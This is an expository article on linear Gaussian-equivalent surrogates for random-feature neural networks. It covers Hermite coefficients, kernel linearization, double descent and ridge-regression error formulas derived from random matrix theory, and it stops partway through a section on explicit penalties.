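# Linear surrogates for nonlinear neural networks on high-dimensional data

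## What a linear surrogate is and what it is meant to predict

A linear surrogate is a linear model with added independent noise, used in place of a nonlinear neural network to calculate the network's error. Its features have the same means and covariances as the network's features. When the inputs have many dimensions, the two models often have nearly the same training and test errors, even though they differ in most other ways. Researchers can calculate the linear model's error with standard tools from statistics and random matrix theory (the study of large matrices with random entries), and so estimate the network's error without training it.

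The idea comes from random matrix theory. In 2010 El Karoui studied a class of nonlinear random matrices whose eigenvalues, in a certain scaling, behave like those of a linear model. In 2017 Pennington and Worah computed the singular values of the matrix that a random one-layer network produces from random data. Work on prediction error followed. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) found that a linear model with Gaussian features has the same limiting test error as a certain two-layer network. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) proved an equivalence of this kind for a wide class of loss functions.

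### The learning problem

A two-layer network takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W with p rows w₁, …, w_p. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to each of the p results and forms a weighted sum:

f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)

The p numbers σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) are the features, and p is the width. A common activation is the ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0). In the random-feature model, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 to approximate kernel methods with less computation, the first-layer weights W are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights a. The rows of W have length one, or close to it, so for a standard Gaussian input each ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ is roughly standard Gaussian.

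Training uses n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The training error is the average squared mistake on those examples, and the test error is the expected squared mistake on a fresh one:

training error = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

test error = E[(y_new − f(x_new))²]

Papers define training and test error differently. Mei and Montanari measure the test error against the noiseless target, which lowers it by the variance of the label noise. Hu and Lu include the penalty described next in the training error.

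Ridge regression chooses the output weights by minimizing the training error plus a penalty λ on their size:

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − aᵀσ(Wxᵢ))² + λ‖a‖²

Write Φ for the n × p matrix whose i-th row holds the features of example i. The minimizer has a closed form:

â = (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀy

As λ shrinks to zero, â tends to the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same solution, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. If Φ has rank n, this solution interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly.

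The formula for â is simple, but its consequences are hard to calculate. The entries of Φ are non-Gaussian, they depend on one another through W and the inputs, and the errors involve the inverse of a large matrix built from them. Theorists therefore study a limit. In the proportional regime, n, d and p all go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed:

p/d → ψ₁ and n/d → ψ₂

In classical statistics, where d is fixed and n grows, the sample covariance matrix of the inputs converges to the true one. It does not converge in the proportional regime, so an error formula has to account for the spread of the sample eigenvalues. For example, if the true covariance is the identity and there are four samples per dimension, every eigenvalue of the true matrix is 1, but those of the sample matrix spread between 0.25 and 2.25, however large n and d become.

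### The surrogate in one line

The surrogate replaces the network's feature vector by a linear function of the input plus noise:

σ(Wx) → μ0·1 + μ1·Wx + μ⋆·z

Here 1 is the vector of p ones, and z is a vector of p independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn anew for each example and independent of x. The three constants are defined by averages over a standard Gaussian variable G: the activation's mean μ0 = E[σ(G)], its linear coefficient μ1 = E[Gσ(G)], and the size μ⋆ of the remainder, where μ⋆² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1². For the ReLU they are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30.

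The activation can be written exactly as σ(t) = μ0 + μ1t + σ⊥(t), where σ⊥ is the remainder. For Gaussian t, the remainder has mean zero and variance μ⋆², and it is uncorrelated with t. Although x and W determine the remainders completely, Mei and Montanari point out that the remainders of two different features are almost uncorrelated. This is because two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of order 1/√d, and the correlation between the remainders is of the order of its square, 1/d. The p remainders therefore have almost the same covariance as p independent noise terms, and the surrogate replaces them with independent noise. The original and surrogate feature vectors then both have mean μ0·1 and, up to small corrections, covariance μ1²WWᵀ + μ⋆²I.

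The labels are unchanged. The same input x generates y and appears in μ1·Wx, so the surrogate's features keep their linear correlation with the target and lose only the link between the label and the remainder.

The one-line formula is an instance of a broader principle, Gaussian equivalence, which Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) state for any feature map in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*. Under this principle, the limiting training and test errors stay the same when the features and the signal behind the labels are replaced by jointly Gaussian variables with the same means and covariances, but the principle fails in some simple settings.

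### What agrees and what does not

The two feature vectors are not close. Because z is independent of x, the expected squared distance between them is 2μ⋆²p. For a ReLU network with 1,000 features, the distance is about 13, while the feature vector has a length of about 22. Individual features also differ. A ReLU feature is never negative and equals zero for half of all inputs, while the matching surrogate feature is negative about a quarter of the time and practically never exactly zero. If the same input is given twice, the network returns the same features but the surrogate returns different ones.

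What the surrogate preserves is a limited set of numbers calculated from the whole feature matrix. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, give this idea a definition. Let Φ be a nonlinear random matrix, Φ̃ a proposed replacement and f a function that turns a matrix into a single number. Then Φ̃ is a high-dimensional equivalent of Φ with respect to f if

f(Φ) − f(Φ̃) → 0

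in probability or almost surely, as the dimensions of the matrix grow at a fixed ratio. (Liao and Mahoney write p for the input dimension and d for the width, the reverse of the letters here.) When the replacement comes from swapping the activation for a simpler function, they call it a linear equivalent. They add that it is not unique and, despite its name, need not be linear.

The definition needs the words "with respect to f" because a high-dimensional random vector is typically far from its mean, even when some functions of it barely vary. Take a vector x of d independent entries with mean zero and variance one. Its expected squared length is d, so a typical draw lies about √d from its mean, the zero vector. A second independent draw x′ is about as far from zero, and the expected squared distance between the two is 2d, so the two draws and the origin nearly form a right-angled triangle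 with two equal sides. At d = 10,000, each draw is about 100 units from the mean, but the average of its entries has a standard deviation of only 1/√d = 0.01. If the entries are Gaussian, the squared length divided by d also stays within a few hundredths of 1.

Similarly, many scalar functions of a large random matrix are close to their means because they combine small contributions from many entries, even though the matrix itself is not close to its mean. Training and test errors are among these functions, so two quite different matrices can yield the same error.

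Concentration guarantees that a quantity settles to some limit for each model, but not that the two limits are equal, as equivalence requires. For example, the share of features equal to zero concentrates at one half for the ReLU network and at zero for its surrogate. The squared distance between the two feature vectors, divided by p, concentrates at 2μ⋆² rather than at zero. Anyone claiming equivalence therefore has to name the quantity and prove or test the claim for it.

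There is good evidence that the surrogate predicts the errors of random-feature models. Hu and Lu describe these errors as macroscopic quantities, which depend only on the first two moments of the features, and the features' exact distribution as a microscopic detail. They simulated the network and the surrogate with d = 200 and n = 600, varied p, and averaged over 100 trials. They ran one regression experiment with ReLU features and squared loss, and one two-class experiment with tanh features and logistic loss. In both, the errors of the two models were already very close at these sizes and matched the theoretical curve. Their theorem covers only odd activations such as tanh, so it doesn't cover the ReLU experiment. Mei and Montanari simulated the Gaussian model with the ReLU's constants at d = 100 and n = 300, and its test errors fell on the curve they had derived for the nonlinear network.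 All of these experiments used synthetic inputs with no structure, which is the most favorable case for the surrogate.

### Two meanings of "linearizing a network"

The literature uses the same word for a different operation, and the two are easy to confuse. The surrogate above is linear in the inputs. Much of the theory of wide networks instead makes the network linear in its parameters. Let θ stand for all the weights and θ₀ for their random starting values. A first-order Taylor expansion around θ₀ gives

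f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This expression is linear in θ but generally still nonlinear in x, because the gradient is a nonlinear function of the input. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs, ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩, is the neural tangent kernel. The expansion is accurate when training barely moves the weights, a situation known as lazy training, which arises in very wide networks with suitable scaling. In that setting the kernel stays close to its starting value throughout training.

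The Taylor expansion requires that the weights move little, but the inputs can have any dimension. Moment matching requires high-dimensional inputs and many nearly perpendicular weight vectors, and it approximates errors rather than the function f. Hastie and colleagues treat the two operations as successive steps from a neural network to ordinary linear regression. They first linearize the network in its parameters, then replace the resulting features with Gaussian ones that have the same covariance. They call the second step the universality hypothesis.

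The random-feature model does not need the first step, because its output is exactly linear in a, the only weights that training changes. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) splits the Taylor expansion of a two-layer network into a part from the output weights, with features σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), and a part from the first-layer weights, with features proportional to σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)x. Freezing the first layer removes the second part and leaves the random-feature model. If training moves the first layer substantially, the features change, and a surrogate built from the initial weights no longer describes them.

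### Double descent

One pattern that any theory of these errors has to reproduce is double descent. Fix n, use little or no penalty, and increase the width p. The test error first falls and then rises to a peak near p = n, the interpolation threshold, where the model first has enough parameters to fit every training label. Beyond the peak it falls again. Near p = n the feature matrix is almost square and badly conditioned, so small fluctuations in the data produce huge output weights. With more features, the model can fit the same labels with smaller weights. Hastie and colleagues give the simplest formula for the peak, for linear regression on p uncorrelated features with label noise of variance τ², a true coefficient vector of squared length r², and γ = p/n. The smallest-norm solution has a limiting test error, measured against the noiseless target, of

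τ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and r²(1 − 1/γ) + τ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

With r² = 5 and τ² = 1, the error is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9, about 10.5 at γ = 1.1 and 3.5 at γ = 2. In the random-feature model, Mei and Montanari found that the peak appears even when the labels contain no noise, and that choosing the best λ at each width removes it.

### What goes in and what comes out

To use the surrogate for ridge regression, one supplies the following.

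| Input | How it enters the prediction |
|---|---|
| Activation σ | Only through μ0, μ1 and μ⋆ |
| Covariance of the inputs | Through the covariance of Wx, and so of the features |
| Target | Through its linear part, the variance of its nonlinear part, and the variance of the label noise |
| n, d and p | Through the ratios n/d and p/d |
| Penalty λ | Relative to μ⋆² |

The inputs need scaling so that each ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ has variance close to one, because the three constants are defined for unit variance. Penalties also need converting. Mei and Montanari write theirs as (p/d)λ‖a‖², so their λ differs from the λ in the formula above.

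For a linear target and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the limiting test error that Mei and Montanari derive depends on the activation only through the ratio μ1/μ⋆ and the rescaled penalty λ/μ⋆². Two activations with the same values of both have the same limiting error, even if their shapes differ.

The surrogate predicts the training error, the test error and the norm of the output weights as functions of width, sample size and the penalty λ. A user can trace the double-descent curve or look for the best λ without training a network. The surrogate does not predict the network's output on a particular input or the values of its individual weights.

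## Computing the surrogate for a given activation

The first step in computing the surrogate for a given activation is to approximate the activation by a straight line. The two standard ways to choose this line give different results. A Taylor expansion suits an activation whose argument barely varies between inputs, while an expansion in Hermite polynomials suits one whose argument fluctuates by order one, as ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ does in the random-feature model.

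### Taylor or Hermite

Liao and Mahoney show the difference with σ = tanh. In their example, y is a fixed vector of length one, and x is a random vector with d independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so x also has length close to one. Their inner product ⟨x, y⟩ has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.045 at d = 500. Tanh is nearly straight over so short a range. Its Taylor expansion at zero gives tanh(t) ≈ t, a line of slope 1, with an error of about 0.00003 at one standard deviation from zero. The approximation works for each draw of x and improves as d grows.

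Now multiply the inner product by √d. Its standard deviation is 1 for every d, and it often takes values where tanh bends. At t = 2, for instance, tanh(t) is 0.96 and the Taylor line gives 2. No straight line stays close to tanh over this range, so Liao and Mahoney match averages instead. They look for the line ψ that satisfies

E[ψ(G)] = E[tanh(G)] and E[Gψ(G)] = E[G tanh(G)]

for a standard Gaussian G. The answer is ψ(t) ≈ 0.606t. It is also the least-squares line, the one with the smallest expected squared distance from tanh(G). At t = 2 it gives 1.21, which is still wrong. The surrogate needs the noise term to make up for such errors.

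### The three coefficients

Hermite polynomials turn this matching into a general recipe. In normalized form they begin

h₀(t) = 1, h₁(t) = t, h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2, h₃(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6

and they are orthonormal under the Gaussian distribution: E[hⱼ(G)hₖ(G)] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Any activation with a finite second moment E[σ(G)²] has an expansion

σ(t) = μ0 + μ1t + μ2h₂(t) + μ3h₃(t) + …, where μk = E[σ(G)hₖ(G)]

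Orthogonality makes the squared coefficients add up to E[σ(G)²]. If we cut the expansion after the linear term, the part left over has variance

μ⋆² = μ2² + μ3² + … = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1²

In practice, then, nobody needs the higher coefficients one by one. Three averages over a single Gaussian variable are enough: E[σ(G)], E[Gσ(G)] and E[σ(G)²]. (Readers of Hu and Lu should note that they write μ2 for the quantity called μ⋆ here.)

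For the ReLU, the mean is μ0 = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The function equals t on the positive half of the line and zero elsewhere, so E[Gσ(G)] and E[σ(G)²] are both half of E[G²], or 0.5. Hence μ1 = 0.5 and

μ⋆² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091

For tanh, μ0 = 0 because the function is odd. Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts for a Gaussian variable, gives μ1 = E[σ′(G)]. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so E[tanh²(G)] = 1 − μ1 ≈ 0.394. Subtracting μ1² gives μ⋆² ≈ 0.027.

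The table adds four activations for which *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data* (Liao and Couillet, 2018) gives closed formulas. The last column is μ1²/(μ1² + μ⋆²), the share of the activation's variance that the straight line explains.

| Activation | μ0 | μ1 | μ⋆² | Linear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(t) | 0 | 0.606 | 0.027 | 93% |
| sin(t) | 0 | 0.607 | 0.064 | 85% |
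| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 73% |
| sign(t) | 0 | 0.798 | 0.363 | 64% |
| cos(t) | 0.607 | 0 | 0.200 | 0% |
| \|t\| | 0.798 | 0 | 0.363 | 0% |

Tanh and sine have almost the same slope, but sine needs more than twice as much noise. For an activation with no closed formula, numerical integration gives the three averages in a fraction of a second.

### Why the higher terms act as noise

Any two remainders are almost uncorrelated, but the matrix contains many pairs, and their small correlations can add up. The argument therefore has to bound the matrix as a whole.

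Liao and Mahoney carry it out for the kernel matrix K, an n × n matrix with entries

Kᵢⱼ = E_w[σ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩)σ(⟨w, xⱼ⟩)]

Here w is a standard Gaussian vector, and the inputs x₁, …, xₙ are independent and uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions. K is the limit of ΦΦᵀ/p as the width p grows with the data fixed. The error formulas in the next section depend on the inputs and the activation only through kernels of this kind, even though ΦΦᵀ/p does not converge to K in the proportional regime.

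For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the numbers ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ and ⟨w, xⱼ⟩ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρᵢⱼ = ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. For such a pair (u, v), the average E[hⱼ(u)hₖ(v)] is ρᵏ when j = k and zero otherwise. Putting the Hermite expansion into the definition of K therefore gives a power series in the inner product:

Kᵢⱼ = μ0² + μ1²ρᵢⱼ + μ2²ρᵢⱼ² + μ3²ρᵢⱼ³ + …

On the diagonal, ρᵢᵢ = 1 and the series sums to E[σ(G)²]. Off the diagonal, ρᵢⱼ has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so each successive power of ρᵢⱼ is smaller by a factor of about √d.

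The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If a change to K has a vanishing operator norm, it moves every eigenvalue by a vanishing amount. Small entries do not guarantee a small operator norm. The linear term has to be kept because, although its off-diagonal entries are only of order 1/√d, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, where X has the inputs as its rows, spread from about 0 to 4 when n = d.

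For terms of degree three and higher, a crude bound is enough. The operator norm is at most the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There are about n² off-diagonal entries, and those of degree three have size d^(−3/2), so the norm is at most of order n/d^(3/2). When n grows in proportion to d, this bound shrinks like 1/√d, and the bounds for higher degrees shrink faster.

The same bound for degree two gives n/d, which does not shrink. The trouble is that ρᵢⱼ² is always positive, with mean 1/d, so its entries reinforce one another. Split it as

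ρᵢⱼ² = 1/d + (ρᵢⱼ² − 1/d)

The constant part forms a matrix of rank one with an eigenvalue of about n/d. The fluctuating part has mean zero, entries of size √2/d and no correlation between different entries. A symmetric matrix of independent entries with that size would have an operator norm of about 2√2·√n/d, because positive and negative entries mostly cancel. The entries here are not fully independent, but Liao and Mahoney take from earlier work on kernel clustering a bound of the same order. At n = d = 1,000 the constant part has an eigenvalue of 1, and the estimate for the fluctuating part is only 0.09. (If n grew like d² instead, √n/d would not vanish and the degree-two term would survive.)

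So off the diagonal, the terms of degree two and above leave only the rank-one piece. On the diagonal they contribute μ2² + μ3² + … = μ⋆² to every entry, which is a multiple of the identity. Collecting what remains gives Liao and Mahoney's linearized kernel matrix:

K̃ = (μ0² + μ2²/d)·11ᵀ + μ1²XXᵀ + μ⋆²I

Their theorem holds as n and d grow at a fixed ratio, for the Gaussian weights and spherical inputs described above. It covers every scalar function of the matrix that is Lipschitz in the operator norm.

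The last term is the reason for the word "noise". Suppose each feature of the surrogate is μ0 + μ1⟨w, x⟩ + μ⋆z, with a fresh z for each input. Averaging the product of this feature at inputs xᵢ and xⱼ gives μ0² + μ1²ρᵢⱼ, plus μ⋆² when i = j. This equals K̃ apart from the small μ2²/d correction. To leading order, the nonlinear remainder is therefore uncorrelated between different inputs, as z is.

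Because ⟨w, x⟩ is symmetric in weights and inputs, the same calculation also yields the feature covariance μ1²WWᵀ + μ⋆²I from the previous section.

The activation therefore hardly affects the shape of the spectrum. For unstructured inputs, the bulk eigenvalues of K are those of XXᵀ multiplied by μ1² and shifted up by μ⋆². The bulk spectra of a tanh kernel and a ReLU kernel on the same data thus differ only in scale and shift.

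### Where the method came from

The first results were for kernel matrices that do not come from a neural network. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied n × n matrices with entries f(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d) or f(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/d), where the inputs have coordinates of order one and f is smooth near the relevant points. Dividing by d makes the argument of f nearly constant off the diagonal, so this is the Taylor case. He proved that, for standard models of random data, the kernel matrix approaches a matrix closely related to a sample covariance matrix in operator norm. Its eigenvalues therefore approach those of the simpler matrix, as do the eigenvectors of well-separated eigenvalues. For a wider class of data, he obtained only the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues.

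El Karoui concluded that although people used kernels to make methods such as principal component analysis nonlinear, the problem became essentially linear again in this setting, and predictions from low-dimensional theory would be badly wrong. He also noted a limitation of the result. Vectors drawn from these models lie close to a sphere and are almost orthogonal to one another, but real data may not have these properties.

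El Karoui's theorem applies to network kernels even though an activation such as the ReLU has a kink at zero. Averaging over w makes the ReLU's kernel a smooth function of ρ, so a Taylor expansion in ρ is valid. The expansion in the previous subsection therefore uses Hermite for the activation and Taylor for the kernel. When inputs have different lengths, the network's kernel also depends on those lengths. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) extends El Karoui's approximation to kernels of that form.

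Cheng and Singer (2012), in *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices*, treated the case where Taylor's theorem gives no help. They rescaled the kernel so that its argument fluctuates at order one, set the diagonal to zero and allowed functions with jumps. Let a be the kernel's linear Hermite coefficient, ν its total variance and γ = d/n. Write m(z) for the limiting average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ, a function from which one can recover their density. Cheng and Singer proved that

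−1/m = z + a(1 − 1/(1 + am/γ)) + (ν − a²)m/γ

The equation is at most cubic in m and depends on the kernel only through a and ν. If the kernel is linear, then ν = a² and the last term vanishes. The result is a shifted and rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard distribution for sample covariance matrices. If a = 0, the eigenvalues follow a semicircle, as they do for a symmetric matrix of independent random entries. The nonlinear part of the kernel therefore affects the spectrum as independent noise would. The theorem assumes Gaussian data and describes only the bulk of the spectrum, not the largest eigenvalue.

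Pennington and Worah moved from kernels to network features in 2017. According to Kanazawa's (2026) review of this literature in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, they assumed independent Gaussian weights and data and found that the limiting spectrum of the feature matrix satisfies a quartic equation. This equation depends on the activation through a small number of Gaussian averages. In 2019 Péché recognized that a linear matrix plus independent Gaussian noise has the same spectrum, and this sum is the surrogate in its present form.

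Unstructured data are of limited interest to practitioners. Liao and Couillet instead studied a mixture of Gaussian classes whose means and covariances differ slightly. They centred the kernel matrix by subtracting the mean of each row and column, and proved an operator-norm approximation for the identity activation and ten nonlinear ones, including the ReLU, sine and cosine. The approximation contains the same linear and identity terms as K̃, plus a low-rank term that represents the differences between the classes' covariances.

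### Activations with no linear part

When μ1 = 0, the surrogate features are a constant plus noise and do not depend on the input. Every even activation, such as |t| or cos(t), has μ1 = 0, and so does the odd function t³ − 3t. For unstructured inputs in the proportional regime, the surrogate model predicts that the features carry no usable information even about a linear target. The bulk spectrum of the feature covariance matrix becomes a scaled Marchenko–Pastur law, as it would if the features were pure noise.

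Such an activation can still be useful on structured data, because the low-rank term then carries information. Liao and Couillet classified activations by which terms are nonzero. The sine, the sign function and the error function respond to differences between class means, while |t|, cos(t) and exp(−t²/2) respond to differences between class covariances. The ReLU responds to both.

They tested this by clustering two kinds of real data without labels, using 32 random features and 128 samples. On images of the handwritten digits 6 and 8, which differ mainly in their means, the identity function σ(t) = t separated the classes with 87% accuracy, the ReLU with 82% and |t| with 58%, not far above chance. On brain recordings from healthy volunteers and epilepsy patients, which differ mainly in covariance, |t| reached 99.5%, the ReLU 91% and the identity 70%. So an activation with μ1 = 0, such as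 |t|, can still work well on some datasets, and a surrogate that keeps only the constant, linear and noise terms would miss its ability to separate classes that differ in covariance.

### Uncentred activations

A nonzero μ0 adds the rank-one term μ0²·11ᵀ to the kernel matrix, and the term's only nonzero eigenvalue grows with the sample size. For the ReLU with n = d = 1,000, this eigenvalue is about 159, while the kernel matrix's other eigenvalues reach only about 1.1. A change of fixed rank cannot alter the limiting distribution of the other eigenvalues, which is why Cheng and Singer set the mean to zero.

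Subtracting μ0 from the activation removes the large eigenvalue and leaves μ1 and μ⋆ unchanged. Centring the kernel matrix has a similar effect. Liao and Couillet note that, after centring, σ(t) + c gives the same matrix as σ(t) for any constant c. The step function that is 1 for positive t and 0 otherwise therefore behaves like half the sign function, and its μ1² and μ⋆² are a quarter of the sign function's.

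Inputs of unequal length cause a related complication. Gaussian inputs, unlike points on a sphere, have squared lengths that vary slightly, and a ReLU feature is larger on average for a longer input. In Liao and Couillet's approximation, these variations in length contribute to the low-rank term for the ReLU, but not for the sine, the sign function or the error function.

### Inputs that do not have unit variance

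The constants in the table assume that ⟨w, x⟩ has variance one. If the variance is v, let g be a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance v. The surrogate, in the form Kanazawa gives, becomes

σ(Wx) → E[σ(g)]·1 + (E[gσ(g)]/v)·Wx + s·z, where s² = Var σ(g) − E[gσ(g)]²/v

Users can estimate v from the data. If the weight vectors have length one and random directions, the estimate is the average of ‖xᵢ‖²/d over the sample.

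The ReLU's constants are easy to convert to a different scale, since doubling its argument doubles its output. For every v, its slope is 1/2, its mean is 0.399√v and its noise variance is 0.091v, so the line always explains 73% of its variance. For other activations the scale matters a great deal. The sine, for example, has slope e^(−v/2), and the line explains 85% of its variance at v = 1 but only 15% at v = 4, which is the result of doubling every input. Using constants from a table without checking the scale of the data can therefore give a very different model from the one the network implements.

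This formula also connects the two linearizations. As v shrinks, the Hermite slope of tanh rises from 0.606 towards 1 and the noise disappears, which recovers the Taylor line. As v grows, tanh behaves more like the sign function, and the noise variance approaches 0.363.

### Complex-valued features

Networks for radio, acoustic and optical signals often work with complex numbers, and for them a single linear term can fail. Consider an activation that returns the real part of its argument h. No complex multiple of h equals the real part for all h, but (h + h̄)/2 does, where h̄ is the complex conjugate. Kanazawa's surrogate therefore has a second linear term. With H the matrix of arguments, one row per input, it reads

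f(H) → μ0·11ᵀ + c₁H + c₂H̄ + Z

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are the average derivatives of the activation f with respect to h and h̄, which generalizes the formula μ1 = E[σ′(G)]. The noise Z also needs one more parameter, because a complex Gaussian variable z with mean zero has a variance E[|z|²] and a pseudo-variance E[z²], and the surrogate has to match both. The pseudo-variance is nonzero when the noise spreads further in some directions of the complex plane than in others.

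Some popular activations need only one linear term. For example, applying the ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts gives c₁ = 1/2 and c₂ = 0. The activation f(h) = h + b|h|²h̄ needs both terms, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2b. Here b is a nonzero constant and h is a complex Gaussian variable with variance one and pseudo-variance zero. The remainder in this example is far from Gaussian, since its average fourth power is 176|b|⁴, compared with 8|b|⁴ for the Gaussian noise that replaces it.

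Kanazawa proved that the expected eigenvalue distributions of the feature covariance matrix and its surrogate converge to the same limit. The proof requires independent Gaussian weights and data in the proportional regime, and the weights, the data, or both must have zero pseudo-variance. His simulations agreed with the prediction in several settings outside these assumptions. It is still a conjecture that training and test errors also agree for complex features.

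## Predicting the error of ridge regression on random features

The constants μ0, μ1 and μ⋆ define a linear surrogate for the network, and random matrix theory gives the surrogate's error. The calculation is shortest for an infinitely wide network, which behaves like linear ridge regression with an extra penalty. At finite width, the random first-layer weights add error, which is largest near p = n.

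### The resolvent and the Marčenko–Pastur equation

Take linear regression first, without a network. Each input x has d independent coordinates with mean zero and variance one. Its label is y = ⟨β, x⟩ + ε, where ‖β‖² = r² and the noise ε has variance τ². Let X be the n × d matrix of inputs and Ĉ = XᵀX/n their sample covariance matrix. Ridge regression with penalty γ‖b‖² on the coefficients b gives

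β̂ = (Ĉ + γI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n

The inverse in this formula is the resolvent Q(z) = (Ĉ − zI)⁻¹ at z = −γ. If Ĉ has eigenvalues ℓᵢ and eigenvectors uᵢ, then Q(z) is the sum of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ/(ℓᵢ − z). It therefore contains the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, and an error formula needs both because the error depends on how β aligns with the eigenvectors.

When n and d are comparable, Q(z) remains random however large they become. Its normalized traces and its bilinear forms aᵀQb nevertheless approach those of a non-random matrix, the deterministic equivalent. Liao and Mahoney derive this matrix by removing one input at a time. By definition Q(Ĉ − zI) = I, which is the same as

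(1/n) Σᵢ Qxᵢxᵢᵀ − zQ = I

Let Q₋ᵢ be the resolvent computed without input i. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a rank-one change, gives

Qxᵢ = Q₋ᵢxᵢ / (1 + xᵢᵀQ₋ᵢxᵢ/n)

Since xᵢ is independent of Q₋ᵢ, the quadratic form in the denominator is close to its mean, tr(Q₋ᵢ)/n. Write c = d/n, and let m(z) be the limit of tr(Q)/d. The denominator is then about 1 + cm. Averaging xᵢxᵢᵀ gives the identity, and removing one input hardly changes Q, so the equation becomes Q/(1 + cm) − zQ ≈ I. The deterministic equivalent is therefore m(z)I, where

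m = 1 / (1/(1 + cm) − z), or czm² − (1 − c − z)m + 1 = 0

This is the Marčenko–Pastur equation. At z = −γ its positive solution is

m = [√((1 − c + γ)² + 4cγ) − (1 − c + γ)] / (2cγ)

The error also requires the derivative of m with respect to z, which is the limit of tr(Q²)/d and so is positive. Differentiating the quadratic equation gives

m′ = m(1 + cm) / (1 − c + γ + 2cγm)

For inputs with covariance matrix C, the same argument gives the equivalent (C/(1 + δ) − zI)⁻¹, where δ solves δ = tr[C(C/(1 + δ) − zI)⁻¹]/n. Liao and Mahoney's theorem allows non-Gaussian inputs, provided that x = C^(1/2)u, where the coordinates of u are independent, with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

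### Bias and variance of linear ridge regression

Substituting y = Xβ + ε into the formula for β̂ splits its error into two parts:

β̂ − β = −γQβ + QXᵀε/n

For inputs with identity covariance, the test error against the noiseless target is ‖β̂ − β‖². The first part contributes γ²βᵀQ²β, the bias, which is present even when the labels contain no noise. The noise contributes τ²tr(QĈQ)/n, the variance. Since QĈQ = Q − γQ², both reduce to m and m′:

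test error → r²γ²m′ + τ²c(m − γm′)

As a check, when γ tends to zero with c < 1, m tends to 1/(1 − c) and the error tends to τ²c/(1 − c), which is the least-squares formula of Hastie and colleagues.

Liao and Mahoney's Proposition 1 has a sign inconsistency. Its formulas for the training and test risks are correct if m′ means the derivative of m(−γ) with respect to γ, which is negative. But the expression they print for m′ is the derivative with respect to z, which has the same size and the opposite sign. Substituting that expression into the risk formulas gives a negative bias.

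### The infinitely wide network

Now let the width p grow much faster than n and d, and subtract μ0 from the activation. The network's predictions then depend on the data only through the kernel matrix K. With coordinates of variance one, the linearized kernel from the previous section is

K̃ = (μ1²/d)XXᵀ + μ⋆²I

apart from a small constant term, which does not matter for a target with mean zero. The noise term appears only on the diagonal, so between a new input x and the training inputs the kernel is (μ1²/d)Xx. With no explicit penalty, the prediction at x is

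f(x) = (μ1²/d)xᵀXᵀK̃⁻¹y = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + d(μ⋆²/μ1²)I)⁻¹y

This is the prediction of linear ridge regression. The penalty is μ⋆²/μ1² when XXᵀ is divided by d. In the units of the previous subsection, where the divisor is n, it is

γ = (d/n)·μ⋆²/μ1²

The nonlinear part of the activation thus acts as a penalty, an effect Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularization. The network fits every training label exactly, but its predictions on new inputs match those of a penalized linear model that leaves some training error. The term μ⋆²I allows the network to fit these remaining errors at the training points without changing its predictions elsewhere.

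An explicit penalty adds to the one already there. If its weight is λ in Mei and Montanari's convention, (p/d)λ‖a‖², then

γ = (d/n)·μ⋆²/μ1² + λ/μ1²

### A worked example

Take a centred ReLU, inputs with independent coordinates, a linear target, two samples per dimension (c = 0.5) and no explicit penalty. The ReLU has μ1² = 0.25 and μ⋆² = 0.0908, so

γ = 0.5 × 0.0908/0.25 = 0.1817

The equation for m becomes 0.0908m² + 0.6817m − 1 = 0, with solution m = 1.2565. The derivative is

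m′ = 1.2565 × 1.6283/0.9100 = 2.2483

The two parts of the error follow:

- bias: 0.1817² × 2.2483 = 0.074 times r²
- variance: 0.5 × (1.2565 − 0.1817 × 2.2483) = 0.424 times τ²

Mei and Montanari's separate formula for very wide networks gives the same two numbers.

With r² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, the test error is 0.074 + 0.212 = 0.286. Ordinary least squares on the same data has no bias, but its variance factor is 1, so its error is 0.5. The wide network interpolates noisy labels but still has a lower error than the unpenalized linear fit because its activation acts as a penalty.

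### When an explicit penalty helps

The built-in penalty may be too large or too small for the data. To find the best value, differentiate the test error with respect to γ. The result is

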